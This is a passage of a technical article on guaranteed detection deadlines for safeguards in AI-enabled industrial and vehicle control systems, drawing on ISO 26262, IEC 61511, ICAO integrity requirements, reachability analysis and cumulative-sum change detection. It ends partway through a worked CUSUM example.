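# Bounded detection latency for AI safeguards in safety-critical control systems

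## What a guaranteed detection time means

A safety monitor has bounded detection latency if it is guaranteed to raise an alarm within a stated time after a fault begins. This matters wherever a machine-learning model helps run a physical process, because an alarm can prevent physical damage only if it comes before the damage occurs.

Suppose a neural network controls the flow of coolant through a chemical reactor. The reactor's thermometer sticks at a normal reading, so as the vessel warms, the network supplies less coolant than the reaction needs. Eight seconds later, the reaction produces heat faster than full cooling can remove it. Two detectors monitor the plant. In testing, each caught 95 of 100 recorded faults, and each gives about one false alarm a month, so they score equally on accuracy. One alarms two seconds after the coolant falls short. The other takes nine seconds, which is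 too late to stop the runaway.

The reactor is invented, but such gaps occur in practice. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026), a study of real-time control that relies on remote computing, defines detection time as the first frame at which a given model on a given platform produces a valid detection with sufficient confidence. That frame varies with both the model and the platform, so safety depends on the model's detection delay as well as the hardware's response time.

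### From onset to safe state

The reactor is an example of an AI-enabled control system, which is a physical process under a controller with at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A safeguard is a detector and the reaction its alarm triggers, meant to keep a fault from causing harm. A fault here can be a broken part, a model error, an input unlike the training data, or an attack.

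Onset is the moment at which the clock starts, which in the reactor example is the moment the coolant falls short. Detection latency runs from onset to the alarm. Reaction time runs from the alarm until the system is in a safe state; let the reactor's emergency cooling need three seconds for that. Tolerance time runs from onset to the point after which nothing can prevent the harm, if nobody intervenes. Engineers derive it from the physics of the hazard, and for the reactor it is eight seconds. The detection deadline, the longest detection latency that still prevents harm, follows by subtraction:

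detection deadline = tolerance time − reaction time − margin

With a one-second margin, the reactor's deadline is 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 seconds, which the two-second detector meets. A detector that alarmed after six seconds would fail even though the reactor would still be intact, because the emergency cooling needs three seconds and only two would remain. For safety, a late detection therefore counts as a miss. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) cites earlier statistical work that treats brief disturbances the same way, counting a temporary change as missed if it is detected only after it has ended.

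Detector runtime, the time a detector takes to compute one output from one input, is only part of detection latency, and often a small part. The nine-second detector might compute each output in five milliseconds. If it takes a reading every half second and alarms only after eighteen suspicious readings in a row, it still needs nine seconds.

### The form of the guarantee

A complete guarantee of detection time reads as follows. For every fault in a stated class, and from every stated operating condition, the alarm comes within D of onset with probability at least 1 − β, at a false-alarm rate of at most α, under listed assumptions. If F is the fault class and X the set of operating conditions, the part about timing is

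$$\Pr\nolimits_{f,x}\left(t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{onset}} \le D\right) \ge 1-\beta \quad \text{for every } f \in F,\ x \in X.$$

For the reactor, the guarantee might be that the alarm comes within four seconds of the coolant shortfall in at least 999 cases out of 1,000, with at most one false alarm a month. It would apply whenever the thermometer sticks, or drifts by at least one degree a second, at any load from start-up to full output. It would hold only if a second thermometer on the coolant outlet is working and delivers a reading every half second. Every part of this guarantee matters, which is easiest to see by removing the parts one at a time.

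A guaranteed detection time has to apply to a stated class of faults, because no detector can catch every possible fault within a fixed time. A failing thermometer that drifts by a hundredth of a degree an hour looks like ordinary noise for days, and a slower drift would go undetected for even longer. The fault class therefore has to specify the sizes and speeds of the faults as well as their names.

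A detection time stated without operating conditions is an average over whatever conditions the test included. During start-up, for example, temperatures normally change quickly, so the same fault may take longer to stand out. Detection time also depends on when the fault begins, since a fault that begins just after a reading can't be detected until the next one. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) accounts for this with a worst-case criterion, which is the lowest probability, over all possible onset times, that the alarm comes within a time T. T depends on the problem, so the user has to choose it.

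Without D, the guarantee is only that an alarm will occur at some point. Much of the classical theory of change detection lacks such a bound, because it minimises average delay under a cap on false alarms. Its criteria favour earlier alarms, but, as *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) points out, they do not require detection within a prescribed window. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues for replacing average delay with the probability of detection in a fixed interval, which is often what practitioners want to know. It also notes that the optimal rule is very difficult to find for any interval longer than a single observation. That difficulty may be one reason average delay is still used.

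If β isn't stated, "the alarm comes within four seconds" could be a claim about every future fault or a description of some past trials. β also has to count late alarms as well as missed faults. A detector that eventually catches 99 faults in 100, six of them after the deadline, has a β of 7%, not 1%.

Without a limit α on false alarms, an alarm that sounds constantly would satisfy the guarantee. This limit should be stated per unit of operating time rather than per check. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per check produces an average of 864 false alarms a day.

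Some recent monitors have guarantees about false alarms but not about detection. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns certificates, which are mathematical functions meant to show that a controlled system stays within safe behaviour. Its monitor has a guaranteed limit on false alarms over all sampling times, but the paper describes the accuracy of detection as an empirical claim. The statistical guarantee in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) likewise limits the probability of an alarm when the certificate is valid. These limits are useful, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy either of them. Both papers also test their monitors in experiments.

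*Infinite Factorial Linear Dynamical Systems for Transient Signal Detection* (2025), a signal-processing paper, comes close to the complete formulation. It aims to minimise the worst-case probability, over every onset, that detection takes longer than a tolerable delay, while capping the probability of a false alarm within any interval of a set length. This covers D, β and α together. However, its "fault class" is a single statistical model of the signal, and a plant would need the same formulation to cover a whole family of faults.

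### Absolute bounds, probabilistic bounds and their assumptions

When β is zero, every fault in the class is detected within D, as long as the assumptions hold. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) proves such a bound for a monitor that checks robot software for violations, such as a missing connection between programs. The bound depends on three delays. The monitor takes samples at most h apart, the robot's middleware takes up to δ to update the records that the monitor reads, and the monitor reports its decision within η of the sample. Suppose a violation starts at time a and persists. The first sample at or after a + δ comes no later than a + δ + h, and by then the records show the violation. The monitor reports it within η of that sample, so the total delay is at most δ + h + η.

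This argument involves no randomness, but it holds only under its assumptions. The monitor must already be running, the violation must last until the decisive sample, and the records must become exact once the software has been stable for δ. Without the last condition, the argument gives no finite bound on the delay, because a missing connection can remain "unknown" indefinitely. In the monitor that the paper describes, h is a five-second cycle plus the time its queries take, so the guarantee, though valid, would be too slow to be useful for the reactor.

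Where noise can hide a fault, the bound usually has to be probabilistic. *OT-DETECT* (2026), on attacks against computer-controlled physical systems, gives a sufficient number of samples d for detecting an attack with a miss probability of at most β:

$$d \ge \left\lceil \frac{\theta h + \ln(1/\beta)}{c} \right\rceil$$

Here h is the alarm threshold (a different h from the robot monitor's), θ is a positive constant from the analysis, and c reflects how quickly evidence builds up after the attack begins. For example, if θh = 5 and c = 0.5, a β of 1% requires 20 samples, 0.1% requires 24, and one in a million requires 38. The required number grows without limit as β approaches zero, so this formula cannot give an absolute bound. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the window, so a value of D means little without the corresponding α.

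Setting β to zero moves all the remaining doubt into the assumptions, and someone has to judge how likely those are to hold, so the absolute bound is not automatically the safer of the two. Attacks make this judgement especially hard. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which deals with learned control of mobile networks, existing guarantees assume that the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random. The strongest one it cites, by Kaczmarek, combines a miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of detection latencies into a limit on the risk of failure over a finite period. An attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs violates the assumption behind that calculation, so a β measured on random faults provides no information about detection under attack.

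### Fast, real-time and low on average

Papers and product descriptions often use words that suggest a bound on detection time without giving one. "Fast" usually refers to runtime. "Real-time" implies a deadline in control engineering, but in work on detectors it may mean only that the computation keeps pace with the incoming data. For instance, *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) treats a safety monitor as useful in its case study only if average inference latency is shorter than the controller's cycle, and mentions 10 milliseconds as the maximum cycle time in an autonomous racing competition. A monitor that meets this requirement may still need hundreds of cycles of evidence before it raises an alarm.

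Worst-case runtime is a better figure than average runtime, but it too measures only how long the software takes to run. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports both worst and average execution times for a robot's safety software, profiled over 10,000 inference cycles in three scenarios. The worst times are the longest observed, and a later cycle may exceed them. They also don't show how many cycles pass before the software recognises a person in the robot's path.

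An average delay hides the long delays that cause accidents. *GridPilot* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts the power draw of AI supercomputers to support the electricity grid. Commands sent through its ordinary Python software had a median delay comparable to that of a dedicated real-time path, but their 99th-percentile delay exceeded 250 milliseconds, which would fail the grid operator's qualification. These are delays in reaction rather than detection, but a median can hide long delays in either.

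A limit on the average detection delay gives only a weak guarantee about any single detection. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continual estimation of AI risk, includes a corollary that converts such a limit into a deadline with a confidence level, which planners usually need. The corollary divides the limit by the tolerated probability of missing the deadline, so an average of at most two seconds guarantees detection within 200 seconds at 99% confidence. The paper notes that this deadline can be loose, but the average alone supports nothing tighter. A detector that alarms instantly 99 times in 100 and after 200 seconds the other time has an average delay of exactly two seconds.

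### Which moment counts as onset

All these figures depend on when the clock starts. The three reasonable choices are when the fault occurs, when it first shows in the data, and when the system first acts unsafely. In the reactor, these moments could be far apart. Suppose the thermometer sticks while the temperature is steady, so its reading remains correct for 40 seconds. Then the vessel starts to warm, and the outlet thermometer disagrees with the stuck one. Three seconds later, the network supplies too little coolant. The table gives the times of the same two alarms, in seconds from each starting point.

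| Clock starts when | Tolerance time | Detection deadline | Latency, quicker detector | Latency, slower detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the thermometer sticks | 51 | 47 | 45 | 52 |
| the readings first disagree | 11 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| the coolant first falls short | 8 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

On every row, the quicker detector meets the deadline with two seconds to spare, and the slower one misses it by five seconds. The choice of onset therefore does not affect the result, as long as latency and deadline are both measured from the same onset. Someone who compared the slower detector's nine-second latency, counted from the coolant shortfall, with the 47-second deadline, counted from the sticking, would wrongly conclude that it has 38 seconds to spare.

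None of the three starting points suits every fault. A clock that starts when the fault occurs covers the entire danger, but a stuck thermometer may do no harm for days, and without an active test of the instrument there may be no bound on detection time from that moment. For a model error, the moment is hard to define because the flaw has been in the network since training. A sensible substitute is the arrival of the first input that the network handles wrongly. Starting from the first sign in the data suits statistical theory, which treats onset as a change in the distribution of observations. It also favours the detector, because it leaves out the time when the fault was hidden, and an attacker who keeps the readings looking normal may prevent the clock from ever starting. Unsafe action is the starting point closest to the harm, so it leaves the least time to respond, and measuring from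 it requires an agreed definition of "unsafe".

### The CSIRO review and its source

In August 2026, five researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and transport. They use "frontier AI" to mean large general-purpose systems, including language models and agents, so their subject only partly overlaps with learned controllers in plants and vehicles. The researchers retained 226 records after screening and compared the assumptions of AI-security research with the conditions operators face. They list bounded detection latency among the assurances that operators need but that are "often absent in research prototypes", along with safe fallback, audit evidence and clear decision authority during incidents.

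They also propose a measure called detection-to-containment latency. Despite its name, it runs from "incident onset or unsafe AI behavior" to effective containment, safe fallback or a handover of authority. It therefore covers both detection latency and reaction time, including the minutes in which an operator interprets the alert and somebody approves a decision. A similar term has a much narrower meaning in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), which concerns network defence for connected devices. There, "detection-to-enforcement latency" begins only once the software's risk decision has met the condition for acting, so it excludes everything before that decision.

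The CSIRO criterion is better for safety, but it is not yet a guarantee. It specifies no fault class, time limit or probability, and the "or" in its starting point allows detection time to be measured from either of two moments, which are 43 seconds apart in the reactor example.

"Often absent" is not a measured frequency, because Thapa and colleagues did not count prototypes with and without a latency bound. They present their discussion of this mismatch as a synthesis of mechanisms "rather than as a prevalence claim", and they acknowledge that their coding of sources involved interpretive judgement. The description is consistent with a narrower survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which found no work in its corpus that guarantees a worst-case response time for a complete AI system under adversarial load.

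The CSIRO researchers cite only one source for bounded detection latency itself, a review of 235 studies of language models in cybersecurity. *LLMs for Cybersecurity in the Big Data Era* (Karras, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) does support the point that timing matters. It describes critical infrastructure with requirements below 500 milliseconds, and recommends using simple rules for most events there and a language model for the ambiguous ones. It also reports that only 12% of the studies quantify the trade-off between latency and accuracy under production workloads, although an earlier passage gives the same 12% for a different question, the effect of retrieval design on latency or accuracy.

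However, the "mean detection latency" pooled in their meta-analysis is the detector's average processing time per alert. Karras and colleagues took the reciprocal when a study reported throughput, and divided total processing time by batch size when it processed alerts in batches. By this method, a system that collects 10,000 events over an hour and then processes them in 100 seconds has a latency of 10 milliseconds, although the earliest event waited an hour before processing began. The review is fair evidence that infrastructure has tight timing needs and that researchers seldom examine the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but its pooled latency figures cannot show how often prototypes lack a bound on the time from onset to alarm.

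## How the deadline follows from the hazard

A detection deadline is a property of the plant. For example, suppose a neural network controls the inflow to a storage tank. The liquid is at 0.80 m, and the tank overflows at 1.00 m. The fastest fault in the stated class raises the level by 2 mm a second, so the tolerance time for the remaining 200 mm is 100 seconds. Closing the inlet valve takes 30 seconds, and the engineers keep 10 seconds as margin. The detection deadline is therefore 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 seconds.

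The deadline does not depend on the detector, so a faster processor would leave it at 60 seconds. Raising the walls by 10 cm would add 50 seconds, and a narrower inlet pipe that halved the fastest rate of rise would add 100 seconds.

Most faults in the class are slower than the worst one. If a fault raises the level at a fraction δ of the top speed, the tank takes 100/δ seconds to overflow, while the valve and the margin still need their 40 seconds:

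$$D(\delta) = \frac{100}{\delta} - 40 \text{ seconds}$$

| δ | Rise (mm/s) | Time to overflow (s) | Detection deadline (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 960 |

A slower fault is also harder to tell from noise, so the longer deadline doesn't by itself make it easier to catch in time.

The calculation assumes that liquid enters at the full rate until the valve has shut, which adds 60 mm to the level. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the level rises by at most 30 mm, and the deadline contains at least 15 seconds of hidden slack. Engineers may prefer to leave that slack alone because equipment slows with age. In a note on response times, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) treats the margin as the increase in response time that a safety function can tolerate during its service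 life. Fouling makes valves stick and sensors respond more slowly, and worn seals can slow a valve even in clean service. If a valve closes in 30 seconds when new and in 38 seconds after some years, it has used eight of the tank's ten seconds of margin.

### The fault-tolerant time interval in road vehicles

Carmakers do the same subtraction but use different terms. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Its 2018 edition defines the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) as the minimum time from when a fault occurs in such a system to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). The interval is measured as if no safety mechanism acted.

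*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out how the standard divides the available time. The fault detection time interval covers detecting and confirming the fault, and the fault reaction time interval covers the move to a safe state. Together they make up the fault handling time interval, which must be shorter than the FTTI:

detection interval + reaction interval = handling interval < FTTI

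The FTTI thus plays the part of tolerance time, with onset at the occurrence of the fault.

The definition specifies a minimum, so the worst case applies. Suppose a steering fault turns a car one degree off course, with 0.9 m between its wheels and the lane marking. The car reaches the marking in 3.7 seconds at 50 km/h and in 1.4 seconds at 130 km/h. If the system has to work on motorways, the minimum is 1.4 seconds, however rarely the car drives that fast.

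The end of the interval is harder to determine than its beginning. At 130 km/h, the same fault allows 1.4 seconds if the hazardous event is crossing the marking, but 2.9 seconds if it is contact with a car 1.8 m away. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but currently rely on subjective judgement for the onset of the hazardous event. A deadline quoted to the millisecond may therefore depend on a much less precise decision about what counts as harm. An earlier paper, *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), notes that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify the FTTI and partition it appropriately, but offers very little guidance on how to do so.

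*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) examines a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. If one channel fails, an arbitration logic has to activate a working fallback within an FTTI of 200 milliseconds. At 130 km/h the car travels about seven metres in that time. The 200 milliseconds must cover the whole switch-over, so the detector has only the time that the other steps don't use.

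The design of the vehicle's electronics affects the handling time. If a function is spread over many components, each adds to that time, and *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* lists this growth in latency as a reason to centralise. However, a central computer is a single point of failure unless the designers duplicate it.

The intervals also apply to deliberate attacks. In *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023), both start when the attack begins. The detection interval ends when the attack is detected, and the handling interval ends when the vehicle is in a safe state. Rearranging the software containers running on the vehicle, which was one part of the measured reaction, took up to 1,710 milliseconds. That may be acceptable for some attacks, but for a hazard with the 200-millisecond limit of the BMW switch-over, a reaction that slow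 would miss the deadline even if the attack were detected instantly.

### Process safety time in industrial plants

Plant engineers use the term process safety time, which appears in both IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries. The safeguard in a plant is typically a safety instrumented function, which is separate from the ordinary control system and consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve.

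The second edition of IEC 61511 introduced a definition of process safety time, which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) reproduces. It is the time between a failure in the process or its basic control system that could cause a hazardous event and the occurrence of that event if the safety function does not operate. According to a note to the definition, this time is "a property of the process only", and the safety function must detect the failure and complete its action soon enough to prevent the event, taking into account any process lag, such as the time a vessel needs to cool.

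Definitions of process safety time differ on when the period ends. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes part 4 of IEC 61508, where the period ends at the time "by which action has to be completed" to prevent the hazardous event. *Process Safety Time*, an entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, attributes to part 2 of the same standard a definition in which the period ends when the event occurs.

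The two endpoints coincide for the tank if closing the valve stops the rise at once, but they differ for the reactor in the earlier example. Its runaway becomes unstoppable after eight seconds. Suppose the vessel bursts only after 20. The correct deadline is four seconds, which is eight minus the four seconds of reaction time and margin. An engineer who subtracted those four seconds from 20 would set a deadline of 16 seconds. The note on process lag in IEC 61511 prevents this mistake only if the reader applies it. The wording in part 4 of IEC 61508 is safer because it includes the point of no return in the definition. Tolerance time also ends at the point of no return.

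Another difficulty is that process safety time starts before the safety function can detect a problem. Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee and head of the safety consultancy Kenexis, described this in a podcast recorded in January 2025, using the example of a reactor whose coolant pump fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while, and then the reactor warms through its normal operating range. The temperature has to rise further to reach the trip point, the value at which the safety function acts, and the metal sleeve around the temperature sensor has to warm up too. Together, these delays may last minutes, all of which count toward process safety time.

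PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) deals with this by dividing process safety time in two. The time to trip runs from the initiating failure to the trip point, and the available response time runs from there to the failure condition. If the vessel would burst five minutes after the pump fails, and the measured temperature reaches the trip point after four, the safety function has one minute to respond. Marszal said that the committee planned to base the response requirement in the next edition on this shorter period and call it maximum equipment response time. The older term would remain in the standard because so many people use it.

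After a process reaches its trip point, detection usually takes less time than the response. Marszal's consultancy generally starts by allowing ten seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic unit and eight for the valve. Typical sensors and logic units need 100 to 300 milliseconds each, but a valve closes at roughly one inch of diameter per second. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, which raises the total to 32 and requires a check that the process allows that much time. Marszal also recommends giving each component its own limit, since a valve supplier can't use a limit set only for the whole function.

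This approach works well when a fault pushes a measured quantity past a fixed limit, but an AI-enabled control system can fail without any reading crossing a limit. If the reactor's only thermometer sticks at a normal value, its reading never reaches the trip point, and the equipment response time never begins. A detector that compares several signals might detect that they disagree before any single reading is extreme, and could then use the minutes before the trip. Its deadline should therefore be measured from the failure, or from the first sign of it in the data.

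In robot safety, engineers can calculate distance from detection latency, because they can choose how far away protection begins. Analog Devices gives 1.6 metres a second as the usual assumption for a person's walking speed. If a robot does not move towards the person, needs half a second to stop and has a detector with a latency of one second, the person walks 2.4 m before it stops. The laser scanner must therefore detect people at least that far away, before any allowance for reach or margin. With a detector half a second faster, 1.6 m would be enough. The slower detector can still be safe, but its protected area takes up more floor space.

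Faults inside the safeguard need a separate calculation. According to Analog Devices, if a self-test runs at fixed intervals, a fault may go unnoticed for one whole interval. In a single-channel system, that interval plus the reaction time must be shorter than the process safety time. With two channels, the second can still bring the plant to a safe state, so the test interval matters less. Time limits can also vary widely with the kind of fault. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* gives limits between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds for external faults, such as wrong wiring, in its input and output modules, but 24 hours for internal faults, such as a defective memory cell. ABB calls these figures "fault reaction time", but they start when the fault appears and so already include detection. Treating them as reaction time in the sense used here would count the detection delay twice.

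### Time-to-alert in satellite navigation

Aviation standards set a permitted probability of failure as well as a time limit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets requirements for satellite navigation in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. One requirement is for integrity, which is how much a user can trust the position the system supplies, including the system's ability to warn when that position is unreliable.

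The requirement has three parts. The alert limit is the largest position error that the system may have without raising an alert. Time-to-alert is the longest permitted time from the moment the system goes out of tolerance until the equipment announces the alert. Integrity risk is the permitted probability that an error exceeds the alert limit and no alert arrives within the time-to-alert. ICAO's figures become stricter as the aircraft gets closer to the ground:

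| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time-to-alert | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, continental | 3.7 km | none | 5 minutes | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Terminal area | 1.85 km | none | 15 seconds | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | none | 10 seconds | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
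| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

For the same satellite fault, the same receiver must therefore raise the alert within five minutes at cruising altitude but within six seconds shortly before landing.

Time-to-alert corresponds to a detection deadline rather than a tolerance time, because it ends at the alert, before the pilot responds. It starts when the aircraft's position error exceeds the allowed limit. A satellite clock that drifts slowly for half an hour may be faulty throughout, but the time-to-alert begins only once the drift has pushed the position error past that limit. This is sensible for navigation, where a small error is harmless. It also gives a detector the chance to find slow faults before the time-to-alert begins.

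The permitted integrity risk determines how reliable the detector has to be. If faults large enough to breach the alert limit occur once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour), then to keep the integrity risk at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the alert can be late or missing for at most one such fault in 1,000. This fraction is the β of the complete guarantee, and it is derived from the tolerable risk and the fault rate rather than from the detector's test results. If faults are ten times as common, β must fall to one in 10,000 to keep the risk the same. A separate ICAO requirement, continuity, limits unexpected interruptions of the service, and therefore also limits false alarms.

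An equivalent rule for the tank might allow, for example, one overfilling fault per million operating hours to go more than 60 seconds without an alarm. The FTTI and process safety time include no such probability. They describe how much time the physical system allows, while the vehicle and process standards address the safeguard's reliability separately, through integrity levels. ICAO's form is closer to what an operator of an AI-enabled control system needs, but it depends on a credible fault rate, which is much harder to obtain for neural network errors than for satellites with a long service record.

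### Deadlines computed during operation

A fixed deadline has to suit the worst state in which the plant may operate. In the tank, at the fastest rise, the deadline at any level L (in metres) is

$$D(L) = \frac{1.00 - L}{0.002} - 40 \text{ seconds.}$$

At 0.70 m the detector has 110 seconds, at 0.80 m it has 60, and at 0.90 m it has 10. If the tank may run anywhere up to 0.90 m, a single fixed deadline must be 10 seconds, even though far more time is usually available.

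Reachability analysis makes it possible to recompute the deadline as the plant moves. It begins with a safe set, which Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, define as the states in which the system's safe and proper operation is guaranteed. Excess pressure in a gas pipeline and zero distance between two vehicles are their examples of critical states outside such a set. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the plant could be in after a time t, given its present state and all the inputs, disturbances and faults under consideration. If S is the safe set, the tolerance time is the longest period during which the whole reachable set stays inside it:

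$$T = \sup\{\,\tau : R(t) \subseteq S \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le \tau\,\}$$

Reaction time and margin still have to come off to give the detection deadline.

Uncertainty about the present state shortens the deadline. If the tank's level measurement may be wrong by 2 cm, the calculation must allow for a true level of 0.82 m when the instrument shows 0.80 m, and the deadline falls from 60 seconds to 50. The learned controller's next command may also be hard to predict. Engineers can avoid modelling the network by including in the calculation every command that the valve can physically carry out. The resulting deadline holds whatever the network does, but it is shorter than it would be if they could prove that the network never uses the valve's full range.

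Computing the exact reachable set is often impractical for realistic plants. Escudero and colleagues note that tight bounds are generally hard to compute, especially when the computation must run alongside a critical control system. They use an ellipsoid that contains the true set. Enlarging the set gives a conservative deadline, because the larger set reaches the unsafe region sooner. If the bound is too loose, however, the deadline becomes so short that the detector fires constantly or the plant can hardly operate.

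Their own method concerns stealthy attackers, who falsify sensor readings but keep the difference between measured and predicted values below the fault detector's threshold. It bounds the commands that the controller could issue while the plant stayed safe under any such attack, and treats a command outside that bound as evidence that an attack is driving the plant towards a critical state. The researchers illustrate this in a simulation of three connected tanks. The method doesn't compute a deadline, because its ellipsoid describes only where a stealthy attack could eventually take the plant, and a deadline would also require the reachable set at each future moment. The researchers observe that stealthy attacks often can't cause quick, severe damage because the attacker has to stay below the threshold. A plant may therefore have a longer deadline for stealthy attacks than for open ones,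 provided that the existing detector reliably catches the open ones in time.

*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), by Lin Zhang, Fanxin Kong and colleagues, uses a computed deadline to set how much recent data an attack detector examines. The system consists of a deadline estimator based on reachability analysis, a log of past data, and a detector that examines a window of recent measurements. A long window averages out noise, which reduces false alarms, but it also dilutes the first signs of an attack and delays the alarm. Zhang and colleagues argue against looking for a single best compromise, and their detector instead uses a longer window while the plant is far from danger and shortens it as the deadline approaches. They tested the system on several simulated plants and a reduced-scale autonomous vehicle, and reported that it could adjust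 its delay to the changing deadline and reduce false alarms when there was time to spare.

In the tank, such a detector could consider nearly two minutes of data at 0.70 m but only ten seconds at 0.90 m. It would raise more false alarms near the brim, where a missed fault leaves the least time to respond. A window that fits within the deadline doesn't guarantee an alarm, because a small attack may not push the average over the threshold. Reachability analysis can establish how much time the detector has if the plant model's assumptions hold, but the probability of detection within that time has to be estimated statistically. The deadline calculation also needs a trustworthy starting state. If an attacker has already falsified the level reading, a deadline computed from it will be wrong, which is one reason to keep a log of earlier data.

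### Hazards that leave no time

At 0.92 m, the tank's deadline reaches zero. Above that level, the valve and the margin together take more time than the fastest fault allows, so even a detector with no delay could not preserve the margin. The operator can keep the level below 0.92 m or install a faster valve. For some hazards, no such options exist because the harm occurs almost at the same moment as the action that causes it.

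Schmid and colleagues list several safety goals with an FTTI of zero milliseconds, because violating any of them is already the dangerous event. The driving function must not switch on unless its components have signalled that they are ready, it must not switch off falsely, and the car must not leave its trajectory and collide. To meet the first goal, each control unit completes its diagnostics before it enters the "ready" state, and the driving function may start only if no failure is present. The researchers also used model checking, which systematically explores the states a formal model can reach, to look for forbidden states before the car is on the road. They found failures that, in their judgement, other analyses would have missed. Model checking covers the arbitration logic and the failure combinations in the model, but not a learned component's decisions about where the car should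 go.

An airbag that inflates during normal driving is another hazard that leaves no useful time for detection, since an alarm can't undo the deployment. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) gives an example of a design with two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits. The airbag deploys only if both circuits close. If each circuit has a one in 10,000 chance of closing wrongly on a given occasion, and the two are independent, the chance that both do so is one in 100 million. However, the airbag is also more likely to stay shut in a real crash, because either circuit can prevent deployment. If each circuit fails to close in one crash out of 10,000, the airbag fails to deploy in about two out of 10,000. Designers have to weigh both kinds of error before they decide how many confirmations an action needs.

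A learned controller can have a similar gate between its output and the actuator. For the tank, the gate would refuse any command to open the valve further if the extra inflow could cause an overflow before the valve could close again. This check delays every control action, including the correct ones, so it must be fast enough not to disturb normal operation.

A gate of this kind can block a bad command, but it can't stop a valve from jamming open. If the tank has to run so full that no shut-off could act in time, the remaining protection is an overflow pipe that can carry the greatest possible inflow, or an inlet too narrow to admit more than the outlet can drain.

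## How fast a detector can decide without too many false alarms

The tank's 60-second deadline may be too short for any detector to meet. Sensor readings are noisy, so a detector needs several of them to tell a fault from chance. A faster computer can't shorten this wait, because the plant hasn't produced those readings yet.

Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks or drifts low, so the neural network lets in too much liquid, but the flow meters on the inlet and outlet still work. A detector can calculate how fast the level should be rising from the flow meters, then subtract the rate measured by the level sensor. Engineers call this difference a residual. In normal operation it averages zero, with a noise standard deviation of 2 mm/s. Assume the detector gets one value per second and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent from one second to the next. If the sensor sticks and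 the fastest fault fills the tank at 2 mm/s, the residual's average rises to 2 mm/s, which is one standard deviation. A fault that fills the tank at a fraction δ of that speed shifts the average by δ standard deviations.

### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single reading is extreme enough, as in the control charts that Walter Shewhart devised for quality control. If the operators accept one false alarm in 30 days on average, or one in 2,592,000 readings, the alarm limit has to be 4.94 standard deviations above zero. The fastest fault raises the average reading by only one standard deviation, so a faulty reading crosses the limit about once in 25,000 seconds. The mean delay is therefore nearly seven hours, but the tank overflows in 100 seconds.

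In the 1950s, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings instead. His method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out alongside its rivals. For the tank, the detector first divides the residual by its standard deviation to get x. It then computes the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable x is with the fault than without it. If f₁ is the probability density of faulty readings and f₀ that of normal ones, the ratio is

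$$\ell = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \delta x - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

For δ = 1 this is x − 0.5, so a reading above half a standard deviation counts as evidence for the fault, and a lower one counts against it. The detector adds ℓ to a running sum W and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

$$W_n = \max(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

It alarms when W reaches a threshold b. Here are six invented readings, with the fault starting at the fourth:

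| Second | Reading x | Log-likelihood ratio | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

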